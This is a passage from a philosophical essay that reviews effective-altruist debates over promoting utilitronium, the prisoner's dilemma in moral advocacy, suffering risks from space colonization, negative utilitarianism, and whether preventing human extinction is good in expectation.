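Tomasik's argument works for almost any unusual goal. He applies it to people who want more complexity, more proofs in number theory or more living things, and to missionaries who could simulate vast numbers of tiny minds that regard Jesus as their savior. But if all these people follow his advice, they will spend their money competing with one another.

The AI researcher Christiano (2013) made this objection in *Against moral advocacy*, two months after Tomasik's essay. He thought it far-fetched that anyone could deliberately change society's long-term values, and he argued that doing so would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. People with different values can each use their resources to increase the total available to everyone or to take a larger share of it. They would all prefer that everyone work to increase the total.

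This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect. Suppose two groups each control half the future, value only their own half, and face a 40 percent chance of survival. If both work against extinction, the chance rises to 42 percent and each group expects 21 percent of the possible value. If one group instead campaigns for a larger share, it gets 55 percent of the future, while the other's work raises the chance of survival to 41 percent. The campaigner then expects about 22.6 percent of the possible value and the other group about 18.5 percent. If both campaign, their efforts cancel out and each expects 20 percent, less than if both had cooperated.

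Christiano said that he would often cooperate in such a situation even without a realistic hope that the other side would return the favor. One of his reasons was that people who reason alike tend to act alike, so a decision to defect is evidence that others will defect too. Another was practical, since altruists depend on the goodwill of everyone else and keep it more easily if they work on something most people want. He was also inclined to give some weight to the preferences of people who would still disagree with him after careful reflection.

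He also doubted that persuasion lasts. He guessed that converting an additional 10 percent of the world to his values would increase the value of the future by less than 1 percent through its effect on far-future values. If about a tenth of a campaign's effect persists, persuasion is still the better option in Tomasik's simplest case, where only 2 or 3 percent has to persist, but not when E is 0.0001.

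Tomasik had already considered the worry that nobody would work against extinction if everyone reasoned like Bob. He thought effective altruists were too few to make much difference, and that most people would go on protecting themselves and their grandchildren anyway. Even if nine of Bob's friends copied him and promoted their own pet values, persuasion might still be ten or a hundred times as effective as the work against extinction they gave up. This addresses the effect on extinction risk but not the money that rival campaigns waste by canceling each other out.

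### What Tomasik withdrew

Tomasik resisted Christiano's arguments at first and then largely accepted them. In a note at the top of the essay on the Reducing Suffering website, he now says he disagrees with it "insofar as it encourages defection on multi-agent prisoner's dilemmas." He did not withdraw the formula or the claim that rare values offer more room for persuasion. He still approves of offering arguments and thought experiments that help people discover what they really care about, since others should welcome that. He rejects pure self-promotion, which uses up resources that could have gone to projects that benefit everyone.

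By 26 July 2013, Tomasik was writing in favor of compromise. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, competing with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of total victory, which it values at 100, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But the welfarists could agree to remove only 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with insects and others that the ecologists care about least. If each side values this deal at 60, both should prefer it to fighting.

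A similar deal might suit supporters of utilitronium. To a total utilitarian, half the universe for certain is worth the same as an even chance of all of it, so any gain from a deal has to come from what the other side wants or from avoiding the losses of a fight. Pearce's compromise of sparing the inhabited regions could provide such a gain.

But compromise doesn't remove the incentive to recruit. Tomasik expects each side's share of a bargain to depend on its chance of winning a fight, so a movement of 5,000 people can't demand much. He says the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering should not settle too early for too little, because it may grow. He also mentions that in 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that charities for and against gun control redirect some of their offsetting funds to a cause both sides support. Tomasik had not heard of any organization doing this, so rivals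 evidently don't start cooperating just because both sides would benefit.

Baumann, a researcher who gives priority to reducing suffering, defends some forms of persuasion against Christiano in his 2017 essay *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*. He argues that values are almost never exact opposites, that good advocacy helps people reflect, and that converts can do useful work in the coming decades even if society's values later drift back. But Baumann is thinking of causes such as concern for animals, which he expects to provoke little organized opposition. Many people would see a campaign to convert the universe into utilitronium as a threat, so his defense applies less well to it.

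### Doubts about the numbers and the values

Michael Dickens, an effective altruist, gave his whole 2014 donation budget to The Humane League. At the time he generally agreed that spreading values was the most important intervention, but he later changed his mind. He found no obvious flaw in Tomasik's mathematics, but he gave the conclusion little weight because the inputs come from intuition rather than evidence about how easily values change.

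Dickens thought the best future would be full of tiny beings feeling as much happiness as possible, but he was not confident enough to promote it. He reasoned that even if he had reflected on his values more carefully than 99.9 percent of people, about 7 million others had reflected just as carefully, and many of them disagreed with him. He preferred to work on preventing extinction, because many moral views support doing so and survival gives people time to correct their mistakes.

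He also thought extinction was more urgent, and put the chance of civilization collapsing within a century at perhaps 20 percent. In the corrected model, that figure weakens the case for putting extinction first. If P is 80 percent, a given percentage cut in the risk is worth only a quarter of what Tomasik's formula implies, because there is less risk to remove. Dickens's doubts about his own values are harder to answer, and supporters of utilitronium have more reason than most people to have such doubts about theirs.

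Dickens expected better information to bring people closer to utilitarianism. He thought that if humans could feel happiness as intense as their worst suffering, they should accept one second of extreme suffering in exchange for two seconds of extreme happiness. A commenter jokingly replied that if humans could be made to appreciate paperclips enough, they should accept the suffering in exchange for two paperclips. The serious objection behind the joke is that altering minds until they agree with a value is not evidence that the value is correct.

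### How much better utilitronium would have to be

Tomasik's result is very sensitive to E. In his example with 5,000 supporters, raising E from 0.0001 to 0.01 increases the number of recruits the campaign needs to match a 0.1 percent gain against extinction, even before the correction. The number rises from 55 to about 5,000, which would double the movement.

Researchers at Forethought examine this kind of assumption in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They ask whether the best use of resources is so much better than other likely uses that futures without it are nearly worthless. One version of the claim is that, excluding harmful and near-best uses, the average likely use has less than a thousandth of the value of the best. Tomasik set his upper limit for E at about this level.

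The relevant comparison is between the best possible arrangement of matter and the things people are likely to build. It isn't enough that nearly all possible arrangements are worthless, since nearly all of them are also not cars, yet General Motors reliably produces cars.

Hedonists can find some evidence on each side. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly.

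The researchers also describe a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of one's life and a 0.1 percent chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. Most people would probably take the guarantee, which suggests they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better. But they may be unable to imagine it, since people did not evolve to feel as good as possible. The researchers remain agnostic, and Tomasik's confidence in a tiny E looks premature.

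Part of *Beyond Existential Risk* supports Tomasik, though. Even if utilitronium is vastly better than everything else, the future need not be all or nothing, because different groups may control different regions of space. A small increase in the share held by people with the best values would then make the future slightly better without changing the risk of extinction. Tomasik's model already allowed for such a division, which is one way his recruits could matter.

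Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* suggests another way to bring about utilitronium. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy and can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something that everyone values, perhaps hedonium or flourishing civilizations. Each owner does better by choosing the simulations, but all of them are better off if they all switch. If most people come to value hedonium even a little, its supporters may gain more from helping the owners agree to switch than from winning converts. Tomasik, however, started from the premise that most people don't value it at all.

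## Why suffering-focused thinkers came to distrust the idea

Pure utilitronium would contain no suffering, yet many people who give priority to reducing suffering distrust the idea of creating it. They think added pleasure does not make up for severe suffering, so a galaxy of bliss can't justify agony elsewhere. They also predict that an attempt to fill the universe with bliss would probably produce something else that contains a great deal of suffering.

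A total utilitarian rejects the moral claim but has to take the prediction seriously. If probes are likely to create more suffering than pleasure, a classical utilitarian should oppose sending them out.

### The 2011 thread on extinction

In the April 2011 Felicifia thread, Hedonic Treader agreed with Nick Bostrom that the future is so large that it matters more than any local question, but thought Bostrom and others assumed too easily that life is generally worth living. The estimated 10⁴¹ extra years of life might belong to minds designed to be free of suffering, or the future might include 10³⁰ or more torture victims.

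Ryan Carey weighted happiness and suffering equally, but that did not settle the matter for him because he was unsure whether people are happy on balance. Another poster, DanielLC, was more confident, arguing that people with the power to choose are unlikely to build a society that makes them unhappy and won't waste limited energy on wild animals.

That reply covers the people who choose, but not any minds they create to work for them. Tomasik worried that programs that learn from reward and punishment might feel the punishments, and that scientists might run conscious simulations. He thought that if suffering is useful for computing, civilizations could plausibly devote a fair fraction of their computing power to it.

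Hedonic Treader answered that if gradients of bliss can do everything pain does, a civilization has no reason to use pain. For example, a suffocating body could feel a strong lust for breathing instead of a desperate need for it. The poster thought neuroscientists could find out whether this is possible. Even if it is, someone might commit to torture as a threat in a conflict.

Jesper Östman added that dedicated workaholics seem far more productive than suffering slaves, so competition might favor digital workers who like their work. His main worry was that crude training by reward and punishment would prove best for high-quality tasks. Tomasik shared this worry and also feared methods that try out many minds and keep the few that cope, which is how evolution produced wild animals. In a later essay, *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, he doubts that humanity's robot descendants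 would care enough to use gradients of bliss even if they could.

Tomasik's fears were mostly about space. Considering Earth alone, he thought human survival might well reduce suffering, because people destroy habitats where wild animals would otherwise go on suffering for two billion years.

### How colonization could multiply suffering

Tomasik set out the full case in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), which he revised until 2019. He estimates a 70 percent chance that space colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents. Writing on Felicifia in March 2013, he had put the figure at about 75 percent.

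This estimate counts only suffering. For a classical utilitarian, colonization could double the amount of suffering and still be good if it created enough happiness. To change a classical utilitarian's mind, Tomasik also has to show that colonization would probably create too little happiness to compensate.

He describes several ways in which suffering could grow:

- Colonists might spread wild animals to other planets, where most would die young and painfully, as they do on Earth.
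- Researchers might simulate evolution on vast numbers of imaginary planets, and rival AIs might simulate wars in detail in order to plan them.
- Large AI systems might contain "suffering subroutines", small component programs similar enough to the pain systems in brains that they really suffer.

His more general argument starts from the tiny fraction of a star's energy that life on a planet captures. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so a civilization that used all of that output would have to cut the suffering per unit of energy more than a billionfold to keep the total from rising. A civilization that made only utilitronium would manage this easily, but one that used the energy for ordinary computing might not.

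Colonists could also reduce suffering. Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to help wild animals on other planets. Tomasik replies that nobody has found any such animals and that environmentalists might want to leave them alone.

Tomasik remains unsure whether space colonization by humans would be better or worse, even though it might keep crueler aliens from taking the same space. Suppose, purely for illustration, that alien colonizers would cause 1 unit of suffering and humane human ones 0.5, but there is an even chance that something inhumane takes over the human project and also causes 1. The human project then causes 0.75 units on average, so it reduces expected suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 75 percent. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident that they would.

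### Why utilitronium is an unlikely result

Enthusiasts for utilitronium could acknowledge all these dangers and still hope to avoid them by converting everything. Tomasik (2017) gives reasons to doubt that any such group would get its way. He thinks a utopia is improbable even if human values of some kind stay in control, because those values conflict. Several factions would want unlimited resources, including hedonistic utilitarians, who would turn as much matter as possible into happy computations, and egoists, who could make endless copies of themselves.

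He thinks any compromise among these factions would favor whoever was powerful when advanced AI arrived, and that massive numbers of suffering subroutines would run even under a compromise most people could accept. When he argued for promoting utilitronium in 2013, he had already assumed that few people supported it.

The essay *No easy eutopia* describes a related view, that only a narrow range of futures achieve most of the value of the best feasible one. This view only partly supports Tomasik's fears, because a future can fall far short of the best and still contain little suffering. He needs the separate claim that ordinary advanced civilizations would produce a lot of suffering.

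Tomasik's June 2013 essay *Omelas and Space Colonization* combines the moral objection with the prediction. In Ursula K. Le Guin's 1973 story, Omelas is a city where everyone's happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a dark room. Tomasik argues that people who think no such city should exist should also reconsider their support for space colonization. He thinks even people who would keep Omelas should hesitate, because he expects the real future to have a far higher ratio of suffering to happiness than Omelas.

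One objection is that the child's suffering in Omelas is certain, while suffering in space is only a risk. Tomasik answers that the citizens don't want the child to suffer either, but can't have their city without it. This works if only expected outcomes matter. But many people accept that building a bridge may kill a worker, and would never sacrifice a worker to get one built. They could reject Omelas and still support space colonization.

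Tomasik had accepted Omelas when he first thought it over in 2006. By 2013 he thought happiness had no value in itself, and by 2022 he gave it a tiny amount of value. He asks readers whether they would bury 1.4 million pigs alive, as happened in South Korea in 2011, to create new happy individuals. Most people would presumably refuse, but he doesn't say how many happy individuals there would be, which a total utilitarian would want to know.

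### Whether pain and pleasure cost the same energy

In his 2012 essay, Carl Shulman asked whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient. He compared H, the units of pleasure per joule from the best possible hardware for pleasure, with D, the units of pain per joule from the best possible hardware for pain. Knutsson reports in a critical reply that Shulman expected by default that H = D, by symmetry.

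The worst pains people know seem much stronger than the best pleasures. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, suggest that evolution may have caused this imbalance and that the same pressures would not apply to minds that engineers design. If so, animal experience is a poor guide to what utilitronium could feel like, and people who give extra weight to suffering because agony feels so much stronger than joy may have less reason to do so.

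If matter can produce suffering as efficiently as pleasure, dolorium is a serious danger. Someone might make it out of sadism or to carry out a threat, and it would take no more energy to make than hedonium. If suffering has 100 times the weight of pleasure, converting 1 percent of the available matter into dolorium outweighs converting the other 99 percent into hedonium, whereas for a classical utilitarian it cancels out only an equal amount of hedonium.

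Knutsson doubts that the comparison means anything until someone defines the units. He asks whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, measured in "fearons" and "pridons", and points out that nobody could begin to answer. One proposal is to count the smallest differences in feeling that a subject can notice, but a machine built to produce as many of these as possible might not seem to people to be suffering especially badly. He adds that even if H = D, hardware for pain could be cheaper or easier to build.

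The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* suggests that if people mainly act to get rid of bothersome needs, there may be no pleasure beyond complete contentment, and so nothing to match the worst pain. Pearce shares the intuition that suffering is worse, but he offers some evidence that pleasure can exceed contentment. Famished rats will not cross an electrified grid for food, but they will cross it to stimulate their own reward systems. This shows how much the rats want the stimulation, which may differ from how good it feels.

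### How the odds and the weight on suffering change the verdict

Suppose that filling the reachable universe with utilitronium would produce 1,000 units of pleasure, filling it with dolorium would produce 1,000 units of suffering, and colonizing it in the ordinary way would produce 10 units of each. Suppose also that if we stay home, nobody else colonizes it and there is no pleasure or suffering. If P is the expected pleasure from colonizing, S is the expected suffering, and w is the weight on suffering, then the value of colonizing is P − wS. Colonizing is therefore worthwhile only if w is less than P/S.

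| Chance of utilitronium | Chance of dolorium | Expected pleasure | Expected suffering | Going is worthwhile if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 109 | 9 | 12.1 |
| 10% | 1% | 108.9 | 18.9 | 5.8 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 19.9 | 10.9 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 2% | 19.7 | 29.7 | 0.7 |

A classical utilitarian, with w at 1, should choose colonization in every case except the last, where dolorium is likelier than utilitronium. Someone with w at 100 should reject it in all four, even when there is no chance of dolorium, because the suffering in ordinary colonized futures is reason enough.

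Utilitronium is ten times as likely as dolorium in both the second and third rows, but the highest acceptable weight falls from 5.8 to 1.8 because the ordinary future matters more when both extremes are rare. A person with w at 3 could therefore support the project if it had a 10 percent chance of success but oppose it if the chance were 1 percent.

### Negative utilitarianism and the end of all life

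A strict negative utilitarian prefers an empty universe to one with any suffering, and no finite amount of pleasure changes that preference. Critics object that such a person should want to end all life. Pearce calls this objection the benevolent world-destroyer argument.

Pearce is a lexical negative utilitarian, so he counts happiness only when choosing between options with equal suffering. In the 2025 interview by Pearce and Joy, he says he would walk away from Omelas, the fictional city whose happiness depends on one child's misery. He also thinks it would have been better if evolved life, with all its suffering, had never existed. But he denies plotting to destroy anything. He says the world has "no OFF switch" and that he wants to remove suffering by rewriting the genes of humans and other animals.

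Pearce also thinks that negative utilitarians should want a blissful civilization, because they want to abolish even boredom and the faintest regret. He claims that, unlike classical utilitarians, they could then leave it alone. This is consistent with his theory if the civilization contains no suffering, because its happiness then makes it better than an empty universe. But on a lexical view, any risk that suffering will return makes the empty universe better, so the multiple genetic safeguards Pearce proposes would have to be perfect.

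Tomasik once wrote on Felicifia that he would press a button to stop posthumans from colonizing the galaxy, but for strategic reasons he argues against trying to stop them in practice. Stopping them would take extreme measures and probably fail, and people would come to hate anyone who cared about suffering. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he proposes letting colonization go ahead in return for more protection against suffering. He cites Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the most successful strategies were never the first to defect. A deal would also turn out well if he is wrong and colonization reduces suffering.

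These are good reasons for actual negative utilitarians to be peaceful, but they don't settle what one should do if one could end all life and no one would be left to object. Knutsson made the same complaint about Shulman's practical reasons why a utilitarian dictator should not replace humanity. His replacement cases also show that traditional utilitarians can't fairly make this objection to negative utilitarianism, because their own theory can also require killing everyone. Neither theory has a firm rule against doing so, and people who want such a rule need a theory that includes it.

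### Whether preventing extinction is good in expectation

If humans die out, they will never make utilitronium or bring about any of the futures Tomasik fears. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that preventing extinction is still good in expectation on most consequentialist views. In their model, projecting today's world into space gives a good future if animals are weighted by their number of neurons, but a bad one if they are weighted by the square root of that number, which gives small animals more weight. Their conclusion therefore rests on other arguments.

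Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future people to deliberately create far more blissful minds than tormented ones. Their main argument is that people may come to share the values we would hold after careful reflection, or to care about things we find neutral, but are unlikely to want exactly what we think is bad. Minds designed for feeling should also feel much more per unit of resources than minds designed for work, so the bliss could outweigh the accidental suffering of sentient tools.

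This answer to Tomasik's prediction does not require a shockwave. With the figures in the table above, utilitronium produces 100 times as much pleasure as ordinary colonization, so converting 1 percent of the universe would match the pleasure from colonizing all of it in the ordinary way. Someone who gives suffering 100 times the weight of pleasure would still not be satisfied, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that strongly suffering-focused views may count colonization as bad. They reply that aliens, or a species that evolves on Earth after humans, might colonize space with even less concern for suffering.

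Tomasik rejected the hope that survivors could decide later whether to colonize space, because he expected future people to choose badly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also give this hope little weight. They argue that anyone good enough to hold back for moral reasons would probably colonize humanely anyway, while the people who would do the most harm would not hold back.

A critic who also gives priority to the far future thinks their conclusion is much less secure. If enough mild pleasure can outweigh any suffering, then a world of perfect bliss is worse than one with vast numbers of people in torment, provided the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely good. A total hedonistic utilitarian has to accept this ranking, but the critic finds it unacceptable and thinks some suffering is too severe for any pleasure to outweigh.

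The critic also argues that a good future needs many things to go right at once, while intense pain is enough to make a future bad. This argument is weak against supporters of utilitronium, because they think intense pleasure is enough to make a future good.

The critic points out that other colonizers would have to be much worse than humans for preventing human extinction to reduce the expected total harm. If there is a 25 percent chance that they would replace us, they would have to cause more than four times as much harm as we would. They would also start later and reach less of the universe.

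Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated that future people would spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on opposite ones. The critic thought 10 times was the most anyone should assume, because people who want to help often do so by creating more life. Changing 40 to 10 was enough to reverse Brauner and Grosse-Holz's conclusion that surviving humans would relieve more suffering elsewhere than they caused. Neither ratio comes from data, so choosing between them is a matter of judgment.

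The critic does not favor raising the risk of extinction, and prefers work on preventing the worst futures. Tomasik had already concluded that someone can oppose space colonization without opposing work to prevent catastrophes. Preventing nuclear war makes colonization slightly more likely, which he considered bad, but it also spares survivors a brutal period that could make their descendants crueler. In one calculation the two effects canceled out exactly, though he admitted that he had chosen the numbers to produce that result.

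He is almost as undecided about who should control advanced AI. In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, he gives a 52 percent probability that human-controlled artificial general intelligence would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. Humans may be more compassionate than an AI with an arbitrary goal, but they are also more likely to create minds like their own, which could suffer in familiar ways. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might have less reason to create such minds, but it would have no moral objection to using them.

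In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding cites the estimate against people who treat human control as obviously good and its loss as obviously bad. He thinks preventing horrific human-controlled futures is about as urgent as preventing horrific AI-controlled ones.
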